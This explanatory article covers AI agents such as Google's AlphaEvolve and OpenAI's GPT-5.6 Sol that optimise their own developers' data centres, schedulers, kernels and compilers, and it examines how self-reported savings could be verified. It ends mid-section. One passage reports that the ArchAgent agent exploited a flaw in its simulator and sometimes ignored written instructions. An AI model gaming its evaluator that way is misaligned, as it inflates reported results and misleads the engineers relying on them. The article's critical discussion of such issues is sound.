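# AI agents that optimise their own developer's data centres, and how the reported savings are verified

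## What is being optimised, and why developers use their own models for it

In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced that one of its AI systems had found a better way to distribute work among the machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the gain averages 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and that the new method had already been in use for more than a year. Google built the AI system, owns the machines, took the measurements and published the result, which raises the question of how anyone outside the company could verify the figure.

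Other companies have since published similar figures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* that its model GPT‑5.6 Sol had helped cut the company's serving costs by 20%. Meta (2026) reports recovering hundreds of megawatts of power through an efficiency programme in which AI systems now do part of the work.

In each case, a developer uses its own agent to change its own infrastructure. Here, a developer is a company that both builds an AI model and operates the machines being optimised. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, running code, reading the measurements, editing a file and trying again. These definitions exclude firms that sell optimisation to others, such as Phaidra (2026), which supplies automatic cooling control to CoreWeave, an AI data centre operator. CoreWeave can at least compare Phaidra's figure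 with its own meters, whereas Google has no customer to make that check when it optimises its own data centres.

A saving is self-reported if its only source is the organisation that achieved it. It is independently verified if it has been confirmed by someone who neither produced the result nor relied on the producer's measurements. A self-reported figure may well be accurate, but its source gains if people believe it.

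### Models, chips and measurements

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It handles text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and writes its answers one token at a time. Its hardware does two kinds of work. Training is the long computation that sets the model's internal numbers, and inference, or serving, is running the finished model to answer requests. Inference runs again for every question a user asks, so any saving there is repeated each time.

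Both kinds of work consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors are slow at this, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once, or similar chips of their own design, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on such a chip. A cluster scheduler is software that decides which machine runs which job.

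Engineers judge all this by throughput, the output per unit of time on given hardware. They compare it with a baseline, which is the measured performance of the system before the change or of a rival system. If a server produced 1,000 tokens per second last week and produces 1,150 after a change, its throughput has risen by 15% against last week's baseline.

### Where a data centre loses capacity

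Much of the electricity that enters an AI data centre is not used for computation. At an event held by the data-centre builder Vertiv in October 2026, Rod Evans, a vice-president at the chip maker Nvidia, estimated that at most 70% goes to AI processing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia afirma que la IA consume solo el 70% de energía* (2026). He said that in a one-gigawatt centre, cooling, power distribution and power conversion take 20%, and wrongly configured server racks, failures and restarts take another 10%. The loss can reach 40% in some cases, which is the figure Cawley (2026) leads with in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*.

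Nvidia and Vertiv have been designing the next generation of data centres together since early 2026, so both have a commercial reason to describe the present generation as wasteful. Other estimates differ from theirs. In Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%*, Wangda Zuo, a professor of architectural engineering at Penn State, puts cooling alone at about 40% of a data centre's electricity. Zuo was speaking of data centres in general and Evans of large AI sites, which may explain some of the gap. Whatever the exact share, there is a lot of electricity to save in the building itself.

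**Cooling and power.** Safety margins in cooling and power are one source of waste. Conventional controllers for liquid cooling wait until a sensor registers a change in the coolant's temperature. Because coolant warms slowly, the response comes three to five minutes late, according to Phaidra, while the chips can go from idle to full load within seconds. Operators therefore keep the coolant colder than the chips need and pay for the extra chilling around the clock. Phaidra sells a remedy for this problem, but the mechanism it describes is basic physics. Power supply has a similar margin because, according to Evans, designers size a centre for peak load and outages, so part of its capacity is unused on a normal day.

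**Chips.** An arithmetic circuit may carry more bits through a calculation than the result requires. AlphaEvolve, the Google agent behind the 0.7% figure, proposed a rewrite that removed such bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google put the change into a forthcoming TPU. Each extra bit is tiny, but it would be repeated on every chip of that design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent has since become a regular tool in TPU design.

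**The cluster scheduler.** Suppose a machine has 64 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory, and a scheduler assigns it four jobs that each need 8 cores and 64 gigabytes. The jobs fill the memory and leave 32 cores idle, which no other job can use because every job needs some memory. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the technical account of Google's agent, calls such leftovers stranded resources. A scheduler can fill the machine more evenly by mixing memory-heavy jobs with processor-heavy ones. Google's scheduler is Borg, and the 0.7% consists of resources that would otherwise be stranded.

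**Serving software** decides which copy of the model answers each request, when it answers, and which earlier results to reuse. If the software spreads requests badly, they queue at one copy while another is idle. An agent that needs thirty requests to finish a task may send the same instructions and history with each one. Unless the serving software has cached the earlier computation, the GPUs process the whole text again every time.

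**Kernels.** A modern chip can multiply numbers faster than it can fetch them from memory, so an inefficient kernel leaves the arithmetic units idle. Engineers reduce this idle time by splitting a large matrix multiplication into blocks, or tiles. Tiles that are too big do not fit in the small, fast memory near the arithmetic units, and tiles that are too small make the chip fetch the same numbers repeatedly. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip, the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) and the operations around the multiplication. Novikov and colleagues describe writing a general rule for choosing the tile size as a major bottleneck for engineers.

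A large fleet also runs a lot of ordinary application code, which at Meta means the software behind its social networks. This code often wastes computation in simple ways, such as a function recomputing the same answer every time it runs when it could have stored the answer the first time.

Savings at different layers cannot simply be added together. A faster kernel saves nothing on a GPU that is waiting for requests, and OpenAI similarly warns that a model can be efficient in isolation and still expensive to serve. Percentages from different layers also measure different things. Google reports that the same work sped up one important kernel by 23% and cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. Both figures can be correct, but the first alone would give a reader a very different idea of the gain.

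### Why the work suits agents

An agent makes progress fastest on tasks where a program can score its attempts. AlphaEvolve's users have to supply this program, called an evaluator, which gives each change the agent proposes one or more numerical scores. Novikov and colleagues consider this requirement both a strength and a limit of the method, since it excludes any task that needs experiments by hand. Infrastructure work meets the requirement easily because running time, memory use and energy are already numbers.

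Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey of research in this area, write the general task as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\min_{a \in A} J(E, a; I) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Feasible}(E, a; I) = \text{true}$$

Here $a$ is a change from the set $A$ of possible changes, $I$ is the input to the task (such as existing code or a record of the workload), $E$ is the environment in which the change runs, and $J$ is the quantity that engineers want to reduce. A change is "Feasible" if it meets the requirements for correctness, security and service. The goal is to find the feasible change with the lowest $J$.

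However, the agent does not observe $J$ or "Feasible" directly. It receives feedback from tests, which may run on a simulator or a recorded workload instead of the live system. Shen and colleagues call this feedback a proxy, and point out that a candidate with a good score may still break a requirement or cost more once a company deploys it. Timing measurements also vary between runs. The work suits agents because a machine can compute the score, but that score can overstate the saving.

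Tests of this sort can run repeatedly without supervision, whereas a human engineer has time to try only a handful of variants of a kernel. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single candidate, because AlphaEvolve needs thousands of attempts where its predecessor needed millions. OpenAI describes a related problem in its serving software, which had too many possible configurations to tune systematically, so engineers relied on broad rules of thumb.

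That much computation can be worthwhile because a scheduler or a kernel runs all day for years, on every machine that uses it. In a hypothetical fleet of one million identical machines, a gain of 0.7% saves the equivalent of 7,000 machines, which the company does not have to buy, house or power. Small losses also add up. Meta, whose code serves more than three billion people, says that a slowdown of 0.1% can mean significant additional power use. Before the agents arrived, its engineers had good tools for detecting such slowdowns but not enough time to fix them all, and a fix that gains 0.1% rarely takes priority over work on a new product.

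Shen and colleagues distinguish seven stages, from chip design to power management. Most of the work with language models has been on the first three (chips, kernels and compilers). Methods for decisions in a running system, such as how to route requests or schedule jobs, are only now emerging. This fits the argument about scores, since testing a scheduler requires a whole fleet or a good simulation of one, while a kernel can be tested on a single chip.

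### Why developers start at home

A good simulation of a fleet requires data that only the operator has. Google's researchers tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules on a simulator that used historical snapshots of the workloads and capacity across Google's own machines. Meta's agents can query profiling data (records of how much processing time each function uses), look up past configuration changes and search the company's code. OpenAI used GPT‑5.6 Sol to analyse its production traffic. NVIDIA (2026) describes using agents to help operate its own GPU clusters, where engineers often have to check several dashboards to trace a fault.

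A developer can give its own agent immediate access to private code and measurements, while an outside contractor would need months of negotiation to get it, if the company granted it at all. This restricted access makes independent verification difficult, because an outsider would need the same code and measurements to confirm a saving as the agent needed to find it.

Developers are also short of capacity. OpenAI says its motive is that demand for its models is growing faster than the supply of computing power. Speakers at the Vertiv event said the main obstacle was electricity, more than chips, and some companies wait several years for the power they need. Infobae cites US Department of Energy estimates that data centres in the United States used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption, up from 1.9% in 2018. Projections for 2028 range from 325 to 580 terawatt-hours.

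In the Bloomberg report *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Malik puts spending by the largest operators at hundreds of billions of dollars. One executive Malik interviewed compares a one-gigawatt data centre to a city the size of Boston, and some planned campuses are more than five times bigger. A company that has to wait years to connect a new data centre to the grid can get more computing from an existing one within a month by changing its software.

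Publishing these savings also helps developers advertise their AI products. Google Cloud, which rents out Google's computing services, cites the 0.7% figure when presenting AlphaEvolve to business customers. OpenAI published its engineering account one day before a round of price cuts, and *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the lower prices as gains passed on to customers. The prices are public, but they also depend on margins and competitors' prices, so they cannot be used to confirm the cost saving.

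The table lists the main reported savings by date. Every figure comes from the company that operates the machines. Novikov and colleagues, for example, work at Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Date | Layer | Reported figure | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2025 | Cluster scheduler | 0.7% of worldwide computing resources recovered, on average | Google DeepMind; Novikov and colleagues |
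| Google | May 2025 | Kernels (training) | One kernel 23% faster; Gemini training time down 1% | Google DeepMind; Novikov and colleagues |
| Google | May 2025 | Kernels | FlashAttention, a kernel used in language models, up to 32.5% faster | Google DeepMind |
| Meta | April 2026 | Application code across the fleet | "Hundreds of megawatts" recovered by the whole efficiency programme, to which agents contribute | Meta |
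| Google | May 2026 | Database software (Spanner) | Write amplification (data written to storage relative to the original request) down 20% | Google DeepMind |
| Google | May 2026 | Compiler | Storage space taken up by software down nearly 9% | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Kernels (serving) | End-to-end serving costs down 20% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Serving software | Token-generation efficiency up more than 15% | OpenAI |

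## How Google's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms

To improve a program, AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of working programs, has a language model change one of them, measures whether the change helped, and uses the better programs as material for the next attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper about using the system in mathematics, compares the process to natural selection, with the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the test of fitness. The language model stays the same throughout a search, so all the progress is in the stored programs and their scores.

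### The loop

An engineer starts with a program that already does the task and puts special comments before and after the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The rest of the code stays fixed. The starting version has to run, but it can be crude. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) began a search for a better compiler rule with a version that always answered "no".

The engineer also writes the evaluator, usually as a Python function. AlphaEvolve treats higher scores as better, so an engineer who wants a shorter running time has to reverse the measurement, for instance by returning its negative. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, and they too have to provide the starting program and the evaluator. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, customers can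 run the evaluator on any machine, fetching candidate programs from Google's service and sending back the scores.

Each cycle of the search has five steps:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, together with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the engineer's background material and instructions for proposing a change. It can vary some of the wording at random, which makes the answers more diverse.
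3. A Gemini model replies with an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the parent program and a new passage to put in its place.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the new program and its scores in the database, where a later cycle may pick it as a parent.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the program's code and its accuracy, 0.862. The model returns a comment that the classifier is too simple, along with two edits. The first increases the number of the classifier's main building blocks from three to six, and the second changes the training method. The evaluator then trains the new classifier and measures its accuracy.

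AlphaEvolve runs many cycles at the same time and uses two models to generate proposals. In 2025 these were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and so produces more proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but occasionally produces a much better one. To save computing time, an engineer can arrange the tests in stages, so that a faulty program fails a small test in the first minutes and only promising programs reach the tests that need more computing.

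If AlphaEvolve always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the database would soon fill with near-copies of that program. The database therefore combines two older methods for preserving variety. One sorts programs into groups by features such as length and keeps the best of each group, and the other maintains several separate populations. Scoring programs on several measures also helps, even when the engineer cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that do well on different measures are built differently and so give the model a wider range of ideas to work from.

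Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones matter. In one test the model received the same initial program every time instead of improved versions, and in another it received no background material. Results got worse in every case. But they ran these tests on two mathematical problems, so it is less certain how much each part contributes to work on data centres.

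Many of the proposals are useless. In the compiler project, more than 65% of the rules were invalid when the model wrote them in full. Chen and colleagues reduced that share to 13% by having the model write the logic of each rule but leave its numerical thresholds open. A conventional tuning program then tried ten sets of values for each rule.

People also do more of the work than a description of the loop suggests. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design part of a processor and found that the models sometimes did not follow written instructions, producing designs that were unrealistic as hardware or broke the task's rules. The team reworded the prompt, made the evaluator deduct points for long code, and checked the final designs by hand.

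Accounts differ on how long it takes to prepare an AlphaEvolve search. Novikov and colleagues say in their May 2025 announcement that they set up most of their mathematical experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts spending many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. When Google reports that a search took days, the figure may not include this preparation.

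### Assigning jobs to machines in Borg

Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, runs hundreds of thousands of jobs across clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each, according to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015). For each new job, Borg finds the machines that can run it, scores them, and chooses one with a high score.

Google let AlphaEvolve rewrite only a function that contributes to the score Borg uses to rank machines. A bad function could therefore waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". The ranking also depends on other objectives, which the function does not affect.

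The engineers treated the task as a packing problem. Each machine is a container with two capacities, processor cores and memory, and each job is an item that takes up some of both. When a machine runs out of one, other jobs can't use what is left of the other. Borg has to place each job as it arrives, without knowing what will come next. The function takes four numbers (the cores and memory the job requires, and the cores and memory free on the machine) and returns a score.

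The search started from the function Borg was already using. Novikov and colleagues do not print it, but it was probably not naive. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), citing the 2015 paper, reports that Borg had moved from its original scoring method to a hybrid one intended to reduce gaps in resource use. If that method was still in use, AlphaEvolve had to improve on a rule that engineers had designed to reduce the same kind of waste.

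Each candidate function ran on historical snapshots in Google's simulator of its fleet. The engineers then tested the best function on recent data not used in the search. This guards against a function that fits only the old snapshots, but not against errors in the simulator, which would affect both sets of data. For example, Borg runs several schedulers in parallel, and when two choose the same resources, the jobs go back to the queue. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether their simulator reproduces such collisions.

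The function that won is short enough to print in full. In mathematical notation it is

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

$$c = \frac{\text{cores required}}{\text{cores free}} \qquad m = \frac{\text{memory required}}{\text{memory free}}$$

$c$ is the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Their name in the published code, "residuals", is confusing because they measure what the job would use, not what would remain. The minus sign means that a large sum in the brackets gives a low score.

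Take a job that needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory, and two machines that have room for it:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 4 cores, 16 GB | 16 cores, 10 GB |
| $c$ | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| $m$ | 8/16 = 0.5 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| $m/c$ | 1 | 6.4 |
| $c/m$ | 1 | 0.156 |
| Score | −3 | −7.48 |
| Free after the job | 2 cores, 8 GB | 14 cores, 2 GB |

Machine A has the higher score, so the job goes there unless Borg's other objectives outweigh the difference. Without the two ratios, machine B would have scored slightly higher, since $c + m$ is 0.925 for B and 1 for A. But the job would take 80% of B's free memory and only 12.5% of its free cores, and $m/c$ adds a penalty of 6.4 for this imbalance.

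The bottom row of the table shows why the penalty is useful. Machine A ends up with 2 cores and 8 GB, exactly enough for another job of the same kind, whereas machine B would have ended up with 14 free cores and almost no memory. Suppose the next job needs 8 cores and 4 GB. Machine A has too few cores for it either way, and machine B can run it only if the first job went to A.

The two ratios are positive and inverses of each other, so their sum is never less than 2. It equals 2 only when a job takes equal shares of a machine's free cores and memory, and is much larger when the shares are far apart. The sum $c + m$ can never exceed 2, because a job cannot take more cores or memory than the machine has free. A serious imbalance therefore outweighs $c + m$, but between two equally balanced machines $c + m$ decides, and the emptier machine scores higher. For the job above, a machine with 16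 cores and 64 GB free would score −2.25, higher than machine A.

The function does not fill the fullest machines first, which may seem surprising because doing so would keep the empty ones clear for large jobs. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but don't explain why this form suits them. Another company could easily copy the formula, but might gain nothing from it if its jobs and machines were different.

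### What Google measured after deployment

After the tests, Google deployed the function across its whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues write that measurements after deployment "confirmed the simulator results" and put the average recovery at 0.7%. An early version of AlphaEvolve found the function, which had been in production for over a year by May 2025.

A measurement on the live fleet is better evidence than a simulation, and many results of this kind are never measured on live systems. But Google has published only the result, not the method, the period it covers, the simulator's prediction, or how much the gain varied around the average. It also does not say what the 0.7% is a percentage of, and a single figure for both cores and memory requires some way of combining them.

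It is also unclear whether Google counts the resources that jobs reserve or those they use. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* cites research on computing clusters in which users overestimated their needs in more than 90% of cases. If the formula uses the amounts that users request, some of the recovered capacity may be room for more reservations, which jobs would not fully use. However, Borg can recover unused reservations, since Verma and colleagues list over-commitment (promising more than a machine has, on the assumption that jobs will not use it all) among its methods. These uncertainties do not make the 0.7% wrong, but they leave it unclear how much extra computation Google gained.

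An alternative to AlphaEvolve was to train a neural network by deep reinforcement learning, in which the network makes decisions in a simulator, receives a reward for good ones, and gradually adjusts its internal numbers. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's function performed better, though they give no figures for the comparison. They also wanted a rule that engineers could understand, debug, predict and deploy easily.

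These practical reasons are convincing for a system on which everything else at Google depends. If Borg puts a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can work out the score by hand, as in the table above. With a neural network, the engineer would have to run experiments to find the reason, because the decision comes from a long calculation whose individual numbers have no clear meaning. The formula's behaviour in unusual conditions is also easy to predict. As memory on a machine runs low relative to its cores, $m/c$ rises and the score for a typical job falls. Engineers can know this without testing combinations that the simulator never produced.

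### Google's other results

Google's other infrastructure results vary in how firmly its publications connect them to a running system.

| Change | Google's wording | Stated to be in production? | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel for training Gemini | "sped up this vital kernel in Gemini's architecture by 23%"; training time down 1% | Yes | Novikov and colleagues, May 2025 |
| FlashAttention kernel | "up to a 32.5% speedup" | No | Novikov and colleagues, May 2025 |
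| TPU circuit | "removed unnecessary bits"; no figure | Accepted for "an upcoming" chip | Novikov and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Spanner database | Write amplification reduced "by 20%" | Implied, but no rollout described | Novikov and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Compiler | "provided insights for" methods that cut software's storage footprint "by nearly 9%" | No | Novikov and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Processor cache | Two days for work that used to take people months | No | Novikov and colleagues, May 2026 |

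The Gemini kernel is the most thoroughly documented of these. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses the tile size for a matrix multiplication, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. The engineers collected the matrix shapes that Google's users worked with, using half for the search and the other half for testing. Tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation, so a poor rule could slow the kernel but should not make its answers wrong. The 23% is an average speedup over a rule written by Google's experts. Training time fell by only 1% because this kernel is a small part of the whole computation.

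Google's account of the labour saved on this kernel is less consistent. The white paper says AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, while the announcement published at the same time says it replaced weeks of engineering. Neither gives a record of the hours, so both figures are best read as rough impressions.

FlashAttention is a fast method for computing attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others in a text. AlphaEvolve edited FlashAttention code that a compiler had already optimised and that people do not normally touch, for one configuration of one model running on GPUs. Novikov and colleagues checked every edit against the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. They report a 32% speedup, plus 15% for the steps that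 prepare the kernel's inputs and process its outputs. They describe its use in terms of "potential", and the announcement also refers to future savings. Google may have deployed the code since, but the reported speedup is evidence of what the agent could do in a test, not of a reduction in Google's costs.

Google has not published a figure for the improvement to the TPU circuit, and its practical value may be small. AlphaEvolve was asked to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised. It removed some bits, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Novikov and colleagues add that the software that later turns such a design into a physical layout found the same improvement independently. The finished chip would therefore probably have been about as efficient without AlphaEvolve, which made the change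 earlier.

This qualification is missing from Google's later publications. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, write that AlphaEvolve sped up the design of the next TPUs by finding "more efficient arithmetic circuits", in the plural. In the update of May 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. AlphaEvolve had by then become a regular tool for TPU design, so Dean may mean a different and better circuit, but readers cannot tell without a description of the circuit or a figure for the power saved.

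### The figures from 2026

Spanner is a database that Google runs across many data centres. It first writes new data in small batches and later merges these into larger files, so it writes the same data to storage several times. If an application saves 1 GB and the database writes 10 GB, the write amplification is 10, and a 20% reduction would lower it to 8. AlphaEvolve changed the rules for when and how to merge. In their update, Novikov and colleagues do not give the original value, the workload, or the effect on read speed, which can suffer when a database merges less often. Writing less saves storage bandwidth and reduces wear, but a 20% reduction in write amplification is not a 20% saving in Spanner's total cost.

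The compiler figure of "nearly 9%" very likely comes from the *Magellan* project, although the update does not cite it. Chen and colleagues report an average 8.79% reduction in program size, and the update thanks several of them for their contributions.

AlphaEvolve has been applied to inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can enlarge a program by duplicating code, or shrink it by letting the compiler delete code that the copy makes unnecessary. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, has a 2,115-line rule for deciding which calls to replace. AlphaEvolve produced a 143-line rule that aims only to make programs small. LLVM checks that a replacement is legal before it applies the rule, so a bad rule cannot make the compiled program incorrect.

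The 8.79% reduction is an average over more than ten of Google's production programs, measured against LLVM's standard rule. Google was already using a neural network for the same decisions, and it achieved an 8.52% reduction on the same programs. A program of 100 MB under LLVM's standard rule would shrink to 91.48 MB with the network and to 91.21 MB with AlphaEvolve's rule. For programs that already used the network, switching to the new rule would therefore save about 0.3%.

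Chen and colleagues state both figures and attribute much of their method's value to its convenience. The new rule is ordinary code, which engineers can read and maintain without building a neural network into the compiler. They warn that a rule with broader aims might not be as short. They also mention that Google uses this kind of optimisation for Chrome on Android phones as well as its cloud infrastructure, so part of any saving would be on users' devices and not in data centres.

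By July 2026 Google's wording had become stronger. The May update says that AlphaEvolve "provided insights for" the compiler methods, so human engineers may have done the rest. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, writing for potential customers, say that AlphaEvolve itself reduced the storage footprint.

*Magellan* also reports searches that went badly, which Google's announcements do not. When Chen and colleagues looked for an inlining rule that would make programs faster instead of smaller, the best rule after 60 rounds was still 2.4% slower than LLVM's. A newer Gemini model, starting from the same crude program, failed to beat LLVM after 100 rounds and about a week of computation. The search succeeded, with a gain of 0.61%, only when the newer model started from the older model's best rule. Program size can be measured exactly and easily, whereas speed varies from run to run and measuring it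 requires running a large program each time, so the evaluator gives a search for speed much less information. Another search, for a rule that assigns values to a processor's fastest storage, produced a result still 0.15% worse than that of the human-written rule.

The cache result appears to come from *ArchAgent*, since the update's acknowledgements include the paper's two lead authors and it describes the work in almost the same words. A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor, and a replacement policy decides what to remove from it when it is full. In two days, AlphaEvolve produced a policy that raised instructions per clock cycle by 5.3% over the best earlier policy on recordings of Google's workloads. On an older, much-studied set of test programs, AlphaEvolve took 18 days to achieve a 0.9% gain.

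Gupta and colleagues obtained these results in a simulator and do not report a chip that uses the policy. They also found that the agent had exploited a flaw in the simulator, a problem that any developer relying on an evaluator may face. The months of human work in the comparison are an estimate of how long it would have taken to design such a policy for Google's workloads, and no team of engineers did the same task alongside the agent. When Gupta and colleagues compare the agent with the effort behind earlier published policies, they put it at three to five times faster than people, a large gain but considerably smaller than a reduction from months to two days suggests.

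## How OpenAI's model rewrote the software that serves it

OpenAI gave its model a wider job than Google gave AlphaEvolve, which worked on one small piece of code at a time with an evaluator to score the results. In the engineering account of 29 July 2026, OpenAI describes how GPT‑5.6 Sol, the most capable of its three GPT‑5.6 models, used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to work on the software that runs the model. The work covered load balancing, kernels, a smaller "draft" model, and the configuration of the servers, but did not retrain GPT‑5.6 Sol itself. OpenAI gives each area a paragraph or so, with no code and only two percentages, so much less is known about these changes than about Google's scheduling formula.

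### Load balancing

OpenAI divides its traffic in three stages. It first routes each request by geography, free capacity and type of chip. It then chooses one of the running copies of the model within a cluster, based on how busy each copy is, how long the request is, and which copy has already cached part of it. Finally, the software splits the computation among the chips that run that copy, the model's sub-networks and the cores of each chip.

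GPT‑5.6 Sol helped OpenAI's engineers analyse production traffic, find sources of imbalance they had overlooked, and test new routing rules. OpenAI says these changes alone "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving its models, but gives no figure.

*Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI's April announcement of an earlier model, describes a change of this kind in more detail. The serving software used to split the requests on a chip into a fixed number of chunks and spread them across the cores. Suppose a GPU has 100 cores and the software always cuts a request into 10 chunks. Ten requests of equal length fill the GPU exactly. If only three requests arrive, 70 cores are idle, and if one of ten requests is much longer than the others, 90 cores finish early and wait. Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote rules that adapt the split to the requests. OpenAI reports that this made token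 generation more than 20% faster. This figure is separate from the 20% in the July account, which concerns cost and a later model.

### Kernels

A language model produces each token by running a forward pass, the chain of calculations that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. An answer of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes. During a pass, the GPU may have to wait for data from memory and for another part of the computation to finish.

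GPT‑5.6 Sol looked for work that the software could do in advance, skip, or run in parallel. OpenAI gives no examples, but engineers often save time by fusing two kernels. For instance, one kernel might multiply two matrices and write the result to memory, and a second might read it back to add something to it. A single kernel can do both steps without writing the intermediate result to memory and reading it back.

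The model also rewrote production kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source GPU programming languages that OpenAI maintains. In Triton, the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of numbers, and the compiler works out most of the details. Gluon gives the programmer control over more of those details, such as how the chip lays out data, so it is harder to use but allows more tuning. OpenAI had trained GPT‑5.6 to write kernels in both languages, and the company has invested in tools that check the results, including FpSan.

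OpenAI attributes the 20% cut in end-to-end serving costs to these efforts, "combined with broader kernel advancements from GPT‑5.6 Sol". It does not explain what the broader advancements were, and they may include kernels that engineers wrote with the model's help. The autonomous rewrites therefore produced only part of the 20%, and OpenAI does not say how much. However, *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale*, an article in the Engineering Leadership newsletter, credits the whole 20% to kernel optimisations an agent made autonomously. The newsletter got its information about serving from OpenAI, in writing.

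A 20% cut in total cost is large for kernel work. Google's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. If GPU time makes up 80% of OpenAI's serving costs, better kernels would have to reduce GPU time by a quarter to lower the total by 20%. That would mean speeding up many kernels, or the few that take most of the time. This is plausible for a new model, whose first kernels may leave a lot of room for improvement, but OpenAI's engineers would then probably have found some of the saving anyway.

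### The draft model

Each forward pass must read the model's weights from memory. When a GPU is handling only a few requests, this reading takes up most of the pass and leaves the arithmetic units with spare capacity. Speculative decoding uses that capacity to produce several tokens in one pass.

A much smaller draft model proposes the next few tokens. The primary model checks all of them in a single pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France" and the draft model proposes "is", "Paris", "and" and "has". If the primary model rejects "and", the pass still yields three tokens: "is", "Paris" and the replacement. If it accepts all four, it adds a fifth of its own. In the standard version of the method, the rule for accepting proposed tokens keeps the output statistically the same as if the primary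 model had written it alone, so a bad draft model wastes time but does not make the answers worse.

Let $a$ be the probability that the primary model accepts a drafted token, and $k$ the number of tokens drafted. The pass always yields one token. It yields a second if the primary model accepts the first guess, which has probability $a$, a third if it accepts the first two, which has probability $a^2$, and so on. The expected output per pass is therefore

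$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

This assumes every guess is equally likely to be right, but in real text some words are much easier to guess than others.

With four drafted tokens, raising $a$ from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the expected output from about 2.77 to 3.36 tokens per pass, an increase of 21%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI. The gain also depends on how long the draft model takes. In the table below, one pass of the primary model takes 1 unit of time, and each guess by the draft model takes 0.05 or 0.10 units.

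| Draft model | $a$ | Time per guess | Tokens per pass | Total time, with four guesses | Tokens per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 1.2 | 2.31 |
| More accurate, equally fast | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.36 | 1.2 | 2.80 |
| More accurate, half as fast | 0.8 | 0.10 | 3.36 | 1.4 | 2.40 |

If the more accurate draft model is half as fast, the gain shrinks from 21% to 4%. Drafting more tokens may not help. With the original draft model, drafting eight tokens instead of four would raise the output to 3.20 tokens per pass, but the extra drafting would take slightly more time than it saved.

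Finding the best compromise takes many experiments, and OpenAI gave this work to GPT‑5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the model designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, varying the draft model's size, structure and features. It also started and monitored the draft model's training, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI reports that the improvements raised "token-generation efficiency" by more than 15%.

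A modestly better draft model could produce a gain of this size. In the illustration, raising $a$ from 0.70 to about 0.77 would be enough if drafting took no longer. But the formula applies to a GPU with spare capacity. On a busy GPU, checking wrong guesses takes computing time away from other users' requests, so the benefit across a fleet can be smaller than for a single user.

### Configurations for each workload

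A model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache. It then generates the answer, reading this cache and adding to it with every token. The first phase needs a lot of arithmetic, and the second needs a lot of reading from memory.

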